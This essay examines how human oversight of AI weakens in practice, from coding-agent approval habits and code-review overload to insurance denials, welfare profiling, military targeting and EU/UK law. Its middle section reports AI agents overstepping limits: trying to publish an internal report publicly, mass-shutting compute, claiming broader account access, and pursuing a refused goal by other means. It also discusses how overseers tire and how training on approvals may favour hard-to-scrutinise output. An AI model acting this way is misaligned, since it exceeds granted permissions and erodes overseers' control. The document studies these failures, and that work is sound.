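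People who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other users, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

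Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. They recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. But people usually describe themselves as more careful than they are, which would make the real figures higher.

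Refusing an agent's request can also achieve less than the user expects. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the alternative was acceptable, because refusing one action doesn't settle whether the agent may pursue the same end by other means.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of these users said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to supervise what the agent is trying to do much more closely than its individual steps, which also supports the idea that they now exercise authority at a higher level.

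### When output doubles but reviewers don't

In most software firms, a second person still has to approve an agent's finished work. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect. The change then binds everyone who uses that code, so approving it is closer to organisational authority than clicking through prompts on one's own machine.

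*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They did so in ten months. By the end of the study, AI had written most of the code in about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

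The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the share they approved without comment stayed near half.

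These are percentages of a growing total, with about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. So people did more reviewing, but unreviewed changes increased about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout and roughly doubled their silent approvals. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overloaded superior.

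The company's rough measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. This offers some reassurance that less human review doesn't immediately harm quality, but it can't rule out slower damage, such as hidden defects or code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. A firm that examines its code less closely may also reverse fewer changes because it notices fewer problems.

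People also did not single out AI-written code for less attention. It was about as likely as other code to get a human review, and after the target was set it took around 20% longer to go from first review to merging. People became the slowest part of the process, and late in the study the company started letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Gwern's argument predicts this response to delay. A developer still submitted each of these changes and could answer for it, but no second person independently reviewed it.

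He and colleagues studied one company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may move more slowly. They also can't tell how much of the doubling AI caused. Comparing developers with their own earlier output suggests that AI raised output by about half, and better models or company-wide changes could account for the rest. The cause makes little difference to reviewers, who faced the extra work either way.

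### Who decides inside AI laboratories and other firms

AI developers use their own agents heavily. Anthropic describes early signs that AI is speeding up AI research. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

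The share of code written measures how much of the work Claude does, while the figure for leading research comes closer to measuring what Ru calls steering. The company's staff supervised that research, and its own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. One would need to know how often the supervisors stopped or redirected a project, and whether they were right to, to judge whether they kept real authority.

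Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff, and the company describes three actions that the classifier stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. Once stopped, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user.

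In all three cases, the machine check worked and a person could still decide what happened next. But these are successes that the company chose to publish. They also show how much can depend on one approval, since a tired engineer who clicked "yes" to the mass shutdown could have destroyed days of other people's work.

Agents can also work when nobody is watching. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Its task had a clear score to improve, so it could check whether each experiment had helped. The engineer could still reject all three changes, but nobody had approved the hundreds of small choices behind them. Vorwerck says that across all Claude Code use, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

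Firms outside the AI industry divide authority in different ways. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, banking, defence and aviation. Nearly all described human review before action as the current default, though many expected to move towards monitoring. The division of authority often varied within a single firm. At one company, for instance, agents wrote and even reviewed code, while people still decided the overall design of its systems.

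A retail bank in the study requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems and accepts that this slows it down. At a national government's digital service, about 94% of staff use generative AI every day, while managers are still writing the policies for its use. The service limits what the model can see instead of relying on people to catch its mistakes, so the model receives no real personal data.

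Another interviewee, who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies, described a case in which engineers gave a vehicle worth $5 million more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle the vehicle went off course, and an automatic cut-off stopped it. The trial took place in a controlled environment, so the firm learned from the mistake without a large loss.

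Bosch and colleagues propose that organisations should match an AI system's authority to their ability to check and contain it, because too much authority creates danger and too many checks waste effort. This is plausible, and they present it as a hypothesis for others to test. But the ability to check can shrink. Several interviewees said that the work of checking was growing faster than people's capacity to do it. One worried that AI was making senior engineers more productive and junior ones less effective, because the juniors couldn't tell when its output was wrong. A firm could therefore end up with too few people able to supervise its agents, even if it gave the agents no new powers.

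### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents is destroying people's ability to oversee them. They say an agent needs supervision while it works, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and some errors don't show in the finished output. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who is trying to get a job done and has to follow plans, commands and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can read them.

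People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they also get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to agents.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could not have arisen with Bainbridge's machines, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system is working well, and may train on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which is harder to scrutinise, even if nobody intends this. Salerno and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their interviews. They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a user's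 real preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study happened within single sessions, and a rest might reverse it. Wu and colleagues also found that supervision is tiring even when agents save work. Half of their respondents said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and test them without their agents.

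Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. People are clearly adapting, but not always in ways that support the objection. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which looks like a useful skill, but a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents have become less careful about permission requests.

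Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help but point out that reading them takes attention that users are short of. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information. The form of the information may matter more than the amount. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. These developers may just be more careful, but the exact changes do give a reviewer something definite to check.

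The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the approval of inattentive people is a poor way to produce them. Anthropic's incident log supports the first point, because most of the agents in it went too far while trying to help.

A different answer, suggested by auto mode, is to take the small decisions away from people so that they have attention left for the important ones. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest setting limits in advance and saving approval for actions that need human judgement. This works only if people examine the decisions that remain. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it is an override rate and has all the weaknesses of that measure. Repeating the tester study with a subtly flawed plan in place of the dangerous command would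 show how many bad plans people catch.

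## Cases in which advice became the decision: insurance, welfare and war

The best-known reports of AI advice becoming the decision come from settings where a mistake harms someone other than the person who approved it, often someone with little chance to object. An insurance doctor who signs a wrong denial, or an officer who approves the wrong name for an air strike, may never learn of the mistake. A developer who approves a bad command often does, because it damages her own project.

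### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, carried out these reviews. A system called PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) held a list of tests and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them. Software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

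Internal documents showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time. Spending a minute on each file would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly six times a full-time schedule. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Processing a denial ordinarily could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them, until PXDX made them cheap to refuse. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, less than a proper review would have cost. Executives therefore made the real decision when they decided to put the test on the list, and the doctors'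 signatures gave the denials the form that state rules required. None of this needed sophisticated AI, since PXDX was a simple matching system.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care. It also disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

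Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

The internal documents make this unusually strong evidence of rubber-stamping. They don't show how many denials were wrong, and some of the refused tests were probably unnecessary. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes a class action in California that accuses Cigna of failing to review claims fairly. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of that case to proceed.

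### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of a stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is harder to judge. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. In the plans' documents, UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In November 2023, patients and their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the tool in place of physicians.

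UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the workflow differently. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient and uses nH Predict to help choose the date of the next coverage review. On that date the coordinator may extend coverage but may not refuse it. If she can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides from the patient's own records without relying on the tool. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that does this work, has about 1,500 coordinators handling continued stays and about 122 medical directors in all.

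On this account, nH Predict makes no decisions, but it influences when a coordinator reviews whether the patient should leave. If the review happens on day 14 instead of day 20, coverage can end six days earlier.

A lot then depends on whether coordinators can depart from the prediction. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, down from an earlier target of 3%. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, a coordinator could still give one patient longer, but she would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. The target might then determine which cases were referred to a physician, even if the physician decided each of those cases conscientiously.

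The best-known figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff report on how insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to an article filed as testimony with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in 2019 and its parent company bought the firm in 2020, so the tool was only one of several changes and the figures do not isolate its effect.

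In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite newer figures from the health department's inspector general. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the denials of nursing-facility admission that patients appealed. It also refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But these figures are from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023. It says it doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation at all, and the court found no evidence to the contrary. An insurer can evidently refuse a lot of care without this algorithm. The 99.7% also covers only appealed denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

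In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, but not the tool's source code. The personnel records may well be more useful than the code for establishing who decided, because they could show what happened to staff who disagreed with a prediction.

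The case is still at an early stage, and its central allegation remains unproven. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved the deadlines for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence.

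### What it helps to require a physician

California responded to such reports with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves those decisions to a physician or another qualified professional. Any software insurers use in the process must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on group data.

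The rule about the patient's own history probably matters more than the rule about who decides. Cigna's doctors already signed every denial, so requiring a physician's decision might have changed only the wording of the company's procedures. But a system that compares a test code with a diagnosis code without looking at the patient's history would be hard to defend under the Californian law. The law still sets no minimum time for a review. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes a little further by requiring the insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

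State laws like these generally don't govern Medicare Advantage plans. Under federal guidance from 2024, those plans may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. UnitedHealth says its medical directors do so.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to screen approval requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can skip the request, but the same companies then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

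According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, while a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Most answers should come within 72 hours. Allowing software to approve requests alone but not refuse them is a sensible way to protect patients if the clinician really examines the refusals.

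The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. They get nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal, and CMS audits their accuracy, cuts their pay for poor results and can remove them from the pilot. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), a legal decision issued in May 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority". News reports often repeat that phrase, which refers to a transfer from the regional contractors that pay Medicare claims to the technology companies, not from people to machines. The contractors still formally approve or deny claims, but they must now follow the companies' determinations. The rules themselves thus create an unusually clear example of formal authority without real authority. GAO left open how the AI would affect decisions in practice.

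*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises about 1,000 pages of government records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%. A company that had earned $100,000 from refusals would keep at least $90,000 of it, whereas it earns nothing by approving. Appeals and the threat of removal therefore have to be the main deterrents to wrong refusals.

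PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that companies in Texas approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after review. More than half of the requests refused at first succeeded later, either because the first answer was wrong or because the doctor had left out a document. These figures don't measure how long clinicians spend on a refusal or how often they overrule the software, so they can't establish that clinicians are rubber-stamping refusals.

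The clearest failures so far are administrative. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed the problems. Another company, Innovaccer, had told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Those requests would have gone through the pilot without AI analysis or human judgement.

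Delays and paperwork can also keep people from getting care even when no one refuses it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who says he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he didn't know he needed approval. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill out a form, and he didn't go.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) compares the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may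 come from doctors who stopped requesting authorization, in which case there is no refusal for a reviewer to correct.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. According to Hanson, opponents might next try to stop it through the spending bill that Congress needs to pass by December 11.

### Sorting the unemployed in Poland and Austria

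Public employment offices use similar systems to ration help. In 2014 Poland began dividing unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 questions, and software assigned a profile based on the answers. The profile determined which kinds of help the office could offer, and people in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get very little.

The clerk could change the profile if she disagreed with it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Researchers at Panoptykon and AlgorithmWatch, a group in Berlin, attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

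The software is unlikely to have been accurate enough to explain an override rate of 0.58%, because it used a short questionnaire to judge something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work, and many employment offices told the government that the profiles were of little use. If clerks doubted the profiles and still left them unchanged, they were rubber-stamping more than over-trusting the software. The override rate also doesn't count any influence clerks could have had on a profile when they recorded the person's answers.

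The Polish government abolished the profiles in 2019 over a legal issue unrelated to the clerks' role. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what data the offices could use for profiling.

Before Austria's system went into full use, the country debated whether counsellors would really make the decisions. The employment service, AMS, planned to predict each jobseeker's prospects from data such as age, sex, education and work history. It would rate prospects as high if the person had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months, and as low if the person had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. AMS wanted to concentrate its more expensive support on everyone in between.

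AMS told its counsellors to treat the prediction as a second opinion and left the final classification to them. But the Austrian data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, partly because it feared that counsellors short of time would routinely accept the result. A federal court lifted the ban that December, pointing to the instructions and training that counsellors received. Austria's highest administrative court set aside the federal court's judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. It asked for a closer look at how far the prediction would determine what counsellors did.

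The planned national rollout didn't happen, so no one knows whether Austrian counsellors would have behaved like Polish clerks. Poland's experience shows that the authority's fear was reasonable. Still, Polish clerks worked under different rules and managers, and AMS at least told its staff what to do when they disagreed with the computer's result.

### Lavender and targeting in war

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender rated people there from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers approved the use of its lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

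One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Confirming that the target was a man would catch very few of these errors. The officers described mistakes that included men who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and these men would all have passed the check.

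The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. Lowering the score that counted as suspicious immediately produced more names. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", then alerted them when a marked person entered his home, where the air force often bombed him along with his family. According to the officers, commanders at first accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

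The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The army has not published records that would let outsiders check how long its officers spent on each name, and as of late 2026 the two accounts still conflict. The six sources broadly agree, which makes their account more than a rumour, but they were anonymous, and their memories of one period may not apply to every unit or the whole war.

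Even a longer check would achieve little if the officer sees only what the system saw. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight may be illusory when the human relies on the same inputs as the machine. Someone with other information, or time to examine the original evidence, can do better. In February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about several people whose files contained one piece of incriminating evidence, a spreadsheet titled "finals". He recognised it as a list of pupils taking an exam, but worried that younger officers under pressure to find targets quickly would have missed this.

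Other armies are trying to choose targets faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, studied an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines military data and helps select targets. About 20 people did work that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

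NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran. The American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used AI tools and said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Without knowing how long people spent on each target or how many they rejected, one can conclude only that the process was fast.

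In Ukraine, a drone operator often chooses the target and AI then steers the drone over the last stretch, keeping it on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that drones with this ability hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones under manual control. The software takes over much of the operator's work but not the choice of target, although the operator may lose the chance to call off the attack.

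### Why these reviewers deferred

The table compares the working conditions. The entries for UnitedHealth's target and for Lavender rest on what staff told journalists.

| Case | Load or time | Targets or pay | Cost of disagreeing | What follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds per denial | Monthly scorecard of cases cleared | Opening the file and reviewing it properly | The patient gets the bill |
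| UnitedHealth | Time per case not public | Stays within 1% of the prediction | A longer stay counts against the target | A coverage review on a date the tool helped set |
| WISeR | 72 hours per request | Share of the savings | An approval earns the company nothing | Medicare's contractor must follow the refusal |
| Poland | A short interview | No known quota | Extra time and a possible conflict with a supervisor | The profile limits the help on offer |
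| Lavender | About 20 seconds per name | Demands for more targets | Further intelligence work | An alert when the person gets home |

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since the bail judges and Colorado's social workers kept making their own decisions with only minutes per case. But they had enough time to read a file, which Cigna's doctors could not have done in 1.2 seconds. Most of the reviewers in the table also lacked at least one of the judges' other advantages, such as independent information or freedom from quotas, and Cigna's doctors seem to have lacked nearly all of them.

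The cases also differ from the court studies in what the organisation wanted. Cigna saved money when its doctors agreed with the software, and commanders in Abraham's report asked the officers for more targets. Managers in these organisations may have noticed that their reviewers had stopped deciding. They chose the list, the threshold or the target, and a reviewer who examined every case would have got in their way. In the Cigna case at least, executives used the software to take authority from the doctors.

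Training a Cigna doctor to resist automation bias would do nothing to fix the problem if she still had to clear 60,000 claims a month.

### How far to trust case reports

Journalists and lawyers investigate these systems because someone complains, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. If 1,000 organisations used advisory AI and reviewers at 20 of them simply signed off on its advice, reporters could write about all 20 without revealing anything about the other 980. A lawsuit would never have uncovered the Colorado trial, where the tool seems to have helped social workers think.

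The sources also have interests in these disputes. UnitedHealth is defending itself in court, and the people who dispute its account are seeking damages. EFF campaigns against the kind of system it describes, but the government records it released are useful regardless of its views. The evidence against Cigna is stronger because the company's own spreadsheets support what former employees said. Lavender has the gravest consequences and some of the weakest public documentation, because armies keep their targeting records secret.

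Most of the reports also lack a comparison with what people would have done without the system. Cigna is an exception, because it had been paying for the nerve test before it added it to its list. For UnitedHealth, the high refusal rate in rehabilitation hospitals suggests that many denials would have happened anyway. Without Lavender, Israeli officers might have found fewer targets or made different mistakes, but nobody outside the army has the data to tell.

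Cigna's records alone are enough to show that a doctor's signature on every denial doesn't guarantee that a doctor has reviewed it. They can't show how often people in other organisations sign without reviewing. Reported cases may overstate or understate the problem, because organisations where review works well rarely make the news, and neither do those where clerks pass on wrong results for years and the people affected never learn that a computer was involved.

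## How laws and courts decide when advice counts as a decision

Every denial at Cigna carried a doctor's signature, so on paper a physician had made each decision. Lawmakers and judges have had to work out when such a signature is enough. Some tests depend on how heavily people relied on the advice, and others on what the reviewer did or could do. Colorado's newest rules go further by requiring the organisation to prove that its reviewer did more than look at a score.

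### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Examples in the preamble include automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruitment without human intervention. A company can still automate such decisions if, for example, the person explicitly consents, but it must let that person contest the result and have a human review it.

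The rules cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company might hope to avoid them by having an employee click "confirm". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that many of the risks are similar when a person formally decides, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility. European data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in guidelines the same year, under which a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

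The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a case involving Uber in April 2023. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts after its software suspected fraud, and said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

Article 22 is harder to apply when the software and the person belong to different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the result to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, SCHUFA disclosed the score but kept the weights behind it secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

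The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. The dispute was over whether a credit score could itself be a decision. Nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The German court that referred the case said a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". From this, the CJEU concluded that lenders "drew strongly" on the score, according to the law firm TLT's summary, *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. When lenders do so, the bureau has already made an automated decision by calculating the score.

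The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, wouldn't have to explain it.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by another law firm, identifies two consequences. Article 22 works as a ban in principle, so people don't have to invoke it for it to apply. It also covers companies that supply scores for others to use, which could include a vendor whose software rates job applicants.

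Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the bureau's customer does with it. If one bank refuses everyone with a low score and another interviews them, the same score is a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. The bureau may not know which it has supplied. The CJEU also gave no figure for how often lenders must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it.

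Later rulings have built on SCHUFA. Austria's highest administrative court soon applied it to the employment service's predictions about jobseekers, although the prediction system and the counsellors belonged to the same organisation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A formula alone is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may help. If the credit bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

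### Being able to oversee a system

The EU's AI Act focuses more on human oversight than on who made a particular decision. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include software that scores job applicants or people's creditworthiness, and many systems used in welfare, policing and the courts.

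Baum and Laux argue that the two EU laws call for different kinds of human involvement. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the system, even if it would run without them. Cigna's doctors were in the loop because they had to sign every denial, but that did not make them effective overseers.

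Baum and Laux also note that two people in the same position may form their judgements differently. A radiologist can examine an image and then compare notes with an AI system, while a surgeon who sees organs through a digital overlay can't form the same judgement without it. How well a person can serve as an independent check often depends on this difference. Article 14 addresses it mainly by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

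Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for hiring software and most other stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 5, 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

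The same act reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, though restrictions remain where they use sensitive data such as health records. They have to inform the person affected, let that person respond and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. A British employer whose recruiter approves a ranking without scrutiny may therefore be acting lawfully if it offers these safeguards. An EU employer in the same position also needs to meet one of the GDPR's exceptions.

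The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should not apply a recommendation as a matter of routine. They need to weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account, and they must have the authority and competence to go against it. These requirements are close to the European guidelines of 2018, so the new wording has probably changed the consequences of poor review more than its definition.

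People can also use English public law to challenge an official who relies on a system. In *Tameside*, a 1976 case about school reorganisation, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know to answer the right question. Some lawyers argue that this duty includes finding out about the source of the advice. If so, an official who refuses a benefit because of a risk score would need to know roughly what the score measures, how often it is wrong and whether it suits the claimant's situation.

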